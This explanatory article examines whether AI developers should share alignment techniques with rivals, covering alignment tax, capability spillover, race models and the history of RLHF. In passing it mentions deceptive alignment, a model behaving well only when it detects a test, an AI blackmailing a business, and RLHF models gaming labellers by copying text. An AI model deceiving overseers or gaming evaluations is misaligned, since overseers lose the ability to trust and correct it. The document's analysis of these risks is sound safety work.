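# Sharing AI alignment techniques with rival developers and the risk of spreading capabilities

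## What is shared, by what routes, and how it can backfire

AI alignment is research into making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Much of it happens at companies that also build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another for customers and staff. These companies are known as frontier developers, a term that also covers state programmes working at the same level. When a frontier developer finds a safety method that works, it can publish it, share it with selected competitors, or keep it to itself.

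Publishing an alignment method may make every rival's system both safer and more capable. Keeping it secret leaves other systems more dangerous than they need to be and leaves other teams to rediscover it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS research programme, lists several commercial motives for secrecy: a company may want to be known as the only safe lab, to have a head start when regulation tightens, or to hide a method that it finds too expensive to use itself. Based on several accounts, the author is confident that frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

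An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or for revealing when it does not. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make its system safer. For example, a company's chatbot might solve fewer mathematics problems after safety training. Raising the floor means improving the safety of the least careful developers. A company with no safety team might, for instance, copy a published training method that stops its model from explaining how to make poisons. A capability spillover is a gain in AI systems' abilities or sales that comes with a safety method. Training a model to respect the limits in a user's request, for example, may also make it better at following long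 instructions of any kind.

The alignment tax largely determines whether anyone will use a method. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into lost performance, the expense of development, and the delay before a model can go on sale. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match its unaligned version. If it must produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of the questions and one on the rest, the tax is 30 per cent (Leike writes 40, which counts the first answer twice). He thought even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since business customers can switch models at little expense.

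*Safety Tax* (2025) still finds a trade-off in models that work through long chains of reasoning: training them to reason weakened their safety, and later safety training restored it but weakened their reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as any drop in the same model's reasoning score after safety training, so there is no tax if the score holds or rises. Under Leike's broader accounting, the tax can even be negative, when the safer system is also the better product. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces capability only slightly and is simple to implement. This favours the paper's own method, which adds synthetic documents to the data a model already trains on and needs no new algorithm.

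A safety method that improves the product can have both a low alignment tax and a large capability spillover. That improvement persuades a careless developer to adopt the method, but it also makes sharing the method risky. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests judging safety work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability, so a method that raises both in step does not count as a clear gain for safety.

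### Why one developer's safety depends on the others

A developer has one reason to care how safe its competitors are, because an unsafe product can harm people other than the customer who bought it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, draw a comparison with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A major AI failure could do much wider harm, and the company that caused it would not bear the whole loss.

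The other answer concerns competition. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its expected place in the race improves, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all of them stay careful, but each has an incentive to be less careful itself.

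Askell and colleagues state that their argument depends on certain conditions, including at least a moderate advantage from being first. In many markets, late entrants do better. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make failures expensive for them. Where the conditions hold, sharing a safety method changes the incentives. Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more readily when a careful company loses little if others fail to reciprocate, and when a careless one gains little by cutting corners. A shared solution to a safety problem helps with both because it makes being careful less expensive for everybody. Companies can still compete on everything else. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly argues that labs could design for safety together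 and still sell different products.

The least careful developer matters more as the field grows. Bostrom (2017), in a philosophical analysis of openness in AI development, observes that a large enough pool of competitors near the front will probably contain at least one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. This is the main reason to raise the minimum safety standard across developers, and it applies even to a developer whose own systems are adequately safeguarded.

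### Field-wide gains and relative gains

Capability spillovers can do two kinds of damage, either of which may worry a safety-minded leading developer. They can advance the whole field, which shortens the time left for safety work, and they can help a rival catch up with the leader. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, treat these as separate risks of cooperation between states, and the distinction also applies to companies.

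If a leading developer is two years ahead of its nearest rival, a safety method that also advances everyone's capabilities by six months leaves the gap unchanged, but powerful systems arrive sooner. If only the rival's capabilities advance, because the leader has already used the method's capability benefits, the most advanced system appears on the same date as before, but the lead shrinks to eighteen months.

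Commercial reasons aside, a cautious leader might mind the smaller lead because, as Bostrom argues, a lead gives a developer time for safety work. Suppose that designing and testing the controls for an advanced system takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer far enough ahead can stop and do the work, while one with a rival three months behind must choose between the controls and the lead. Similarly, if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of its rivals could accept the slowdown.

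Bostrom considered the tighter race a bigger problem than faster progress, and expected extra openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of the field. His argument is theoretical and concerns openness in general, mainly about science and source code. He judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. The dispute over methods such as RLHF is about whether sharing them meets that condition.

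The remedies differ as well. A leader worried about relative gains can ask for something in return, wait to publish until its rivals are close to finding the method themselves, or share it only with developers too far behind to threaten it. These measures do little about a field-wide gain. If two leading companies swap methods with large capability spillovers, neither loses ground to the other, but both move faster. To limit a field-wide gain, a developer has to share only methods that add little capability, or reach an agreement that slows everyone down. Bucknall and colleagues note that the risk of advancing dangerous capabilities overall may be a reason not to pursue the research even alone, whereas concern about relative gains is not.

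Timing affects both calculations. Bostrom argues that if the most dangerous systems are still far off, knowledge that a developer releases now would probably have spread anyway by the time they arrive, so early openness does less harm than late openness. The relevant comparison is with what would have happened, and when, if the developer had not shared the method.

### Five routes

Alignment methods spread by several routes. These differ in how much working knowledge they pass on (the data, code and practical experience needed to make an idea work) and in whom the developer can exclude.

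A published paper is available to every developer. It gives the idea and the evidence for it, but usually leaves readers to rebuild much of the work. According to Leike, aligning GPT-3 with RLHF took OpenAI about nine months, which included collecting prompts and example answers, several rounds of training, comparisons by human labellers, a final evaluation and debugging. Later, with data and code to reuse, the company could produce a pretty good model in about three months. A competitor with only the paper presumably needed closer to nine. A developer can also delay a paper, which protects its lead for a while but doesn't keep the method from others permanently. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

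Released code and data supply much of what a paper leaves out. Once the files are public, the developer has little control over who runs them, and the main remaining barrier to using them is computing power. Companies have their own reasons to hesitate to release them. Askell and colleagues point out that code and datasets are hard to separate from product plans and internal infrastructure. Bostrom raises a different worry, that labs building on the same code may inherit the same flaw and their systems may all fail in the same way.

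Direct transfer means passing a method to chosen recipients through staff, code or documents. It can convey more working knowledge than any other deliberate route because the recipients can ask questions, and it excludes everyone else unless the method leaks. In an intermediate case, OpenAI gave a small number of research partners access to its language model GPT-2 in 2019 while releasing the model to the public in stages. Bucknall and colleagues mention that close contact can expose sensitive information, and that a hostile partner might plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in whatever the two sides build together. Companies must also comply with competition law.

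Staff who change employers take with them experience that papers leave out. Their old company does not choose who benefits and gets nothing in return. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former member of OpenAI's technical staff saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and suggests that this may help labs that are near one another. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the mechanism is ordinary. If it works as described, a developer that withholds a paper delays the spread of its findings for an uncertain length of time.

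Finally, a rival can imitate a released product. The product doesn't reveal how it was made, but it shows that a result is possible and that customers want it, which spares others some dead ends. Rivals can also collect a model's answers and train their own systems on them. A developer can forbid this in its terms of service and limit access, but it cannot sell a product while hiding what the product does. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries in which late entrants benefit from the leader's research and from what the leader learned about demand. It is harder to say how far this holds for safety methods, since a rival may copy a model's helpful manner without the safeguards behind it.

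### Methods, tests, warnings and standards

The discussion so far has covered shared methods, which have the most direct spillover because they change how the recipient's system behaves. Developers and governments also share other things.

Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on tests is unlikely to push the frontier forward directly, because a test measures a system without improving it. The risk comes from elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model to learn the worst it could do. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone who wants a system with that ability. Government AI safety institutes face the same problem when they share test methods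 with each other. Detailed methods would let more institutes run the tests, but *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that a leak could help malicious actors bring out the capabilities the tests look for.

Sharing test results can backfire even when the test itself stays secret. Scores on dangerous tasks tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company that sees a competitor's results may learn that it is behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes this risk and suggests reporting whether a model's scores cross high thresholds, which reveals less detail.

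Findings about dangers are safer to share than techniques. If one lab discovers that its model behaves well only when it recognises a test, telling other labs lets them look for the same problem and gives them hardly any capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends that developers promptly report unexpected or important alignment issues to one another. The risk is mainly to the reporting lab, whose reputation may suffer. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said that policy work was much harder to publish when it described a problem without a solution. Some findings are still risky to share. An estimate of how useful a model would be for a particular crime, for example, could encourage someone to steal the model.

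A standard sets out what developers ought to do and usually codifies what the participants already know, so Bucknall and colleagues expect little spillover, field-wide or relative. They worry more that states and companies will shape the drafting to their own advantage. A standard also does not make a developer safer if it signs without changing its practices. They rate standards, together with methods for verifying claims about AI systems (how much computing power a training run used, for example), as easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or tests. These are expert judgements about risk, and the paper does not try to measure the benefits. Training methods such as RLHF are not among the four areas it compares, so evidence on them has to come from individual cases.

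Three questions apply to each case. The first is who adopted the method, since the minimum safety standard among developers has not risen if only those who were already careful took it up. The second is how much performance, money and time adopters gave up, since a method that spread because it had no drawbacks, or even brought a net benefit, is little evidence of whether companies would accept one that set them back. The third is what capability the method gave the whole field or particular rivals beyond what they would soon have had anyway.

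## A simple model of when sharing lowers the risk

A worked example can put adoption, the gain in safety and the capability spillover on one scale. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

Suppose a careful developer and a less careful rival are each building a very powerful system. The careful developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival a 12 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the joint risk, meaning the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, is 1 − (0.96 × 0.88), or about 15.5 per cent. Most of this risk comes from the rival, so even if the careful developer made its own system completely safe, the joint risk would still be 12 per cent.

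The careful developer now finds a method that would cut the rival's risk by 30 per cent, from 12 per cent to 8.4 per cent. If the rival adopts it, the joint risk falls from 15.5 per cent to 12.1 per cent. The rival has an even chance of adopting it, so sharing lowers the expected joint risk to 13.8 per cent, a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points.

The method's capability spillover, however, shortens the time left for safety work. Suppose each month of lost preparation adds 0.5 points to the joint risk. A spillover of two months then adds one point, and sharing still lowers the risk overall. At about three and a half months, the added risk cancels the benefit of sharing. With a larger spillover, sharing raises the risk, so a developer that wants to lower it should keep the method to itself.

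In general, sharing lowers the risk when

$$p \times c \times r_2 \times (1 - r_1) > h \times m$$

Here *p* is the chance that the rival adopts the method, *c* is the fraction by which adopting it cuts the rival's risk, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the original risks of the careful developer and the rival, *h* is the risk that each lost month of preparation adds, and *m* is the number of months lost. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.12 × 0.96, or 0.0173. The factor 1 − *r*₁ appears because a safer rival makes no difference if the careful developer causes a catastrophe.

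A shared method therefore does the most good when a dangerous developer is willing to use it. Such developers may be rare, because careless companies tend to adopt only the methods that improve their products. Those methods also usually spread more capabilities.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even point moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the others stay put.

| Assumption changed | Points of risk removed | Spillover at which sharing stops paying |
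|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.5 months |
| The rival has a 10 per cent chance of adopting the method | 0.35 | 0.7 months |
| The rival had a 60 per cent chance of finding the method in time anyway | 0.7 | 1.4 months |
| The rival spends 30 per cent of the added safety on going faster | 1.2 | 2.4 months |
| Each lost month adds 2 points of risk | 1.7 | 0.9 months |

A rival's refusal to adopt a safety method does the most damage when the rival can still take the capability ideas from the published paper. If the two are inseparable, a rival that refuses the method also goes without the capability. Sharing then stops lowering the risk only if the spillover from adoption exceeds about seven months.

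The row on independent discovery assumes that the rival would have found the safety benefit on its own, but not the capability gain. If it would have found both together, the harm and benefit of sharing shrink by the same proportion, and the break-even point stays at three and a half months. In practice, companies look for capability gains all the time, so a rival would probably have found this one before the safety benefit. That favours sharing, because the rival would have made the gain anyway.

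Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk once protection improves, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how large the effect could be among AI companies. In its model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The race covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the starting case, the labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

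Gan then makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the labs had kept their pace, the risk would have fallen from 75 to 63 per cent. But a safer path makes speed less dangerous, so the labs raise capability research to 61 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the labs' faster pace offsets 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain, so a better method still lowers the risk in this model.

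By the same calculation, a month's delay at the racing pace removes about two percentage points of catastrophe probability, or about 1.3 points if the starting risk is 25 per cent. Both are well above the half point in the worked example. But Gan finds that delay is harmful if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, because it only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems already in use. The harm from a spillover therefore depends on what safety researchers would have done with the lost months. The number of months lost is just as hard to estimate, and for RLHF it is disputed.

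### What happens to the lead

The worked example counts only field-wide gains. It also treats each developer as an independent source of danger, whether or not it wins the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare that assumption with one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The winner-only assumption suits a technology that becomes dangerous only at the end of the race, and it makes relative gains matter much more.

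Suppose the careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of winning. With the original risks of 4 and 12 per cent, the overall risk is 6.4 per cent. Sharing the method, with the same even chance of adoption, lowers it to about 5.9 per cent. But if the spillover also raises the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 40 per cent, the overall risk is 6.5 per cent, slightly higher than without sharing. An increase of about nine percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to cancel the benefit.

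*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that a smaller lead can also make the leader less careful. Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing to one another, from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

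When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could overtake only by dropping its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 0.3 chance of a prize worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5 to it, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to lower its safety further. If sharing a method narrows the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

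Armstrong and colleagues do not model the sharing of a safety method, but they suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce enmity. In this example, enmity would have to fall by a third to make up for the smaller lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful. If the companies pledged half the prize to causes that they rated at 0.4 on the enmity scale, and believed that the winner would pay, the effective enmity would drop from 0.5 to about 0.31. A leader with the reduced lead of 0.2 could then choose a safety level of 0.64.

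The model also supports sharing more directly. Risk falls as the alignment tax shrinks relative to the differences in capability between teams, so a shared method that lowers the tax for everyone reduces risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average risk is 67 per cent. Halving the alignment tax for both teams reduces it to 42 per cent. But if publishing the method also raised the number of serious competitors from two to five, the risk would return to 67 per cent.

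Bostrom worries about that last possibility in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the front. Safety research is probably fairly open in any case, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about complete openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The labs would slow to the pace that a binding common rule would set. In the model, this stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 6. In practice, papers appear late, which gives the publishing lab a head start, and companies keep some research private, which gives them a reason to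 race again. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, can also read the papers. The result therefore gives little support for publishing a few methods, which is the choice developers actually face.

Which developer to help is a separate question. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers divide computing power between performance, which wins the race, and safety, which prevents disaster. *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls this the safety-performance trade-off and notes that it interacts with what developers know about their rivals' capability. Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing power. This differs from sharing a method with that developer, but both give a competitor more to work with.

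Which developer it is better to help depends on the alignment tax, the performance lost by making a system safe. If the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better than helping the leader, because a laggard that falls further behind cuts corners on safety. If the tax is high, it is better to help the leader, because a closer race tempts both to cut corners. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes the outcome less safe. These results come from calculations for selected values, not general proofs. The calculations also don't cover sharing knowledge, and the paper leaves to future research the cases in which sharing "productivity-enhancing insights" promotes safety.

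A leader may want something in return for its help. Jensen and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some technology with a laggard, provided the laggard leaves the race. Such a trade avoids the problem of the shrinking lead, but it requires a way to check that the laggard has stopped.

Sharing a method can also reveal how advanced its inventor is. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Later work by Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager is more favourable to disclosure. Jensen and colleagues summarise it as finding that making capabilities public reduces risk except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

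### Who pays for the research

The model so far assumes that the safety method already exists, but someone has to pay to develop it. Suppose a method would remove two points of joint risk if two companies used it, and each company would pay $100 million to remove one point. The method is worth $200 million to each company and $400 million to the two together. If it costs $300 million to develop, neither will pay for it alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. Each would like the other to pay and then share the result, which is the free-rider problem.

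The danger gives labs the same incentive to move too fast, even when none of them share techniques. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own third of the risk that its speed adds. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, and lose a lot if none do.

Companies still have commercial reasons to do safety research and share it. A business whose AI system blackmails it may give up on AI altogether, so one company's safety failure can reduce its competitors' sales. If the system only fails at a task, the business will switch to a competitor whose system succeeds. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to share safety findings than capability findings. This incentive is weaker where customers can easily compare safety behaviour. If one chatbot refuses harmless requests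 and another does not, customers will notice, and the better company has a commercial reason to keep its method secret.

Bostrom lists other reasons to do research even when the results are published openly. Doing research builds the skill needed to use other people's results, copying takes time, and talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. He also distinguishes a voluntary decision to publish from a general rule that pushes everyone to publish. Such a rule could reduce research by making it harder to profit from new ideas, whereas a developer that publishes for altruistic reasons has already accepted that cost. A duty to share safety methods could therefore lead companies to develop fewer of them unless it came with joint funding.

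### A partial solution that looks complete

Some alignment researchers argue that sharing a method could increase risk even if it adds no capability. If the method solves a large part of the alignment problem and several well-funded companies mistake it for a full solution, they may release a powerful system that they would otherwise have held back. For example, a technique might specify a system's goals correctly but do nothing about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

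In the worked example, the rival's 12 per cent risk might already reflect a testing programme that removes 40 per cent of the danger. Without testing, the risk would be 20 per cent. The new method removes 30 per cent of the danger, so if the rival trusts it too much and drops the testing, the risk is 14 per cent. Sharing the method has then raised the risk, because the rival overestimated how much safer the method would make it. This differs from a company that takes more risk in response to a real gain in safety.

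A developer could publish the method together with its flaws, but this works poorly if readers do not believe that the remaining problem exists, as some will not in the case of deception. A stronger argument for sharing is that companies intent on building powerful AI will go ahead with or without a solution, so a partial one is better than none. Secrecy also prevents outside critics from finding flaws in the method, and it makes sense only for a group that could complete the solution alone. With no spillover, sharing raises the expected risk in this example only if more than about 64 per cent of adopters drop their testing, which also supports publication. For a method whose limits are easy to misread, showing it first to a few outside experts would be a reasonable compromise.

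### What the models leave out

These models understate how hard it is to transfer knowledge. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that Trager and colleagues represent shared knowledge as an amount, although knowledge consists of evidence and a way of interpreting it. Neither the worked example nor the race models describe how a recipient learns, so they can't represent a rival that copies only the part of a method it finds useful.

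These models also simplify the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume one winner and one moment of danger, while Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no endpoint and companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Jensen and colleagues treat computing power as the only input, and the labs in Gan's model choose a fixed research share for the whole takeoff period. A company that could watch its rivals and adjust from month to month might behave differently.

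Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a game similar to the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where careful developers pay more and move more slowly. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever got furthest won a prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with their share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

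The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60 per cent, and their appetite for risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. Unplanned analyses suggest that players reacted to their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust.

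If companies behave like these players, they may respond less to the size of a risk than Gan's model implies, so a safer method would cause less risk compensation. Their position in the race would matter more. A laggard that caught up with the help of a shared method might feel less pressure to cut corners, while the leader might feel more. The experiment supports this only indirectly. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. The researchers also never varied the competition, and the players had no safety method to share.

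## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how a safety method improved products

RLHF is the main real-world example of an alignment technique that spread to rival developers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals their designers had not intended. Six years after their first joint paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using RLHF to train competing chatbots.

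### How the algorithm works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how good a summary is or how tactful an answer is. People can usually say which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a score.

Nobody can read every answer a model produces during training, since there may be millions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would choose, and used it to score the behaviour people never saw. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the first model's behaviour.

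The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the gap between two numbers determines the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices people actually made look as likely as possible. For a single comparison they minimise the loss

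$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *w* is the answer the person chose and *l* the one they rejected.

Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) includes Jan Leike's example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A starts with theories of gravity and relativity, while answer B says that people went to the Moon and took pictures. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, so it predicts a 62 per cent chance that a person will prefer A. The labeller, the person paid to compare the answers, picks B. The loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. It would have been 0.47 if the labeller had picked A. Training lowers the loss by raising B's score and reducing A's. If many similar comparisons bring the scores to 0.9 for B and 0.6 for A, the predicted chance of B winning rises to 57 per cent and the loss on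 this comparison falls to 0.55.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. Suppose the original model gives answer B once in 1,000 attempts and the new one gives it once in 50. The ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries of news articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the penalty is 0.3, and B's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.6. If the new model gave B once in five attempts, the reward would be 0.37.

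For a given β, the best model under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of models to summarise Reddit posts, each with a weaker penalty than the last and so pushed harder towards a high score, and asked people to judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

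### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, gives its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions and train it to favour the highly rated ones. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection.

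When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback in a first version. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Leike and Shane Legg, both then at DeepMind, co-authored the resulting paper. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With 30 minutes to five hours of this feedback per task, the system learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the real score. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

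Christiano wanted to move to language models immediately. A prototype in mid-2017, with an older type of model, did not look promising enough to scale up, and he admits that his timetable was about two and a half times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team in 2018, which produced the paper by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It took only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of the model's stories. Labellers preferred the new continuations to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time when the aim was a happy tone and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

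The method worked less well for summaries, although labellers rated them highly. After 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the model had largely learned to copy, and 98 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the source. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

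Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. For the 2020 paper, the researchers trained labellers more closely, until the labellers agreed with them 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The results already suggested that the method could be used commercially. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries.

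Christiano thought this work looked ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the alignment team. The product work resulted in InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which other businesses use its models. They had been in beta there for more than a year. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

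ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest public account of the method in a commercial product. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves reading time, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. Most of the prompts came from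 OpenAI's customers.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. That share fell to 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt.

This improvement took little computing power. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The final RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 and the imitation stage another 4.9, together less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. That figure leaves out the contractors' wages, failed experiments and the nine months that Leike counted for the whole project. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, RLHF was a better investment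 than making the model a hundred times larger.

The method did have a performance tax. After RLHF the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, among them SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced the losses by mixing in some of the original task, predicting ordinary text, during reinforcement learning. The objective became

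$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(x')\right]$$

where *x′* is a passage from GPT-3's original training data and γ sets how much this term counts. Labellers liked the result about as much as before. The model now beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Simply raising β did not work as well, because it lowered the reward a good deal and never fully recovered the test scores.

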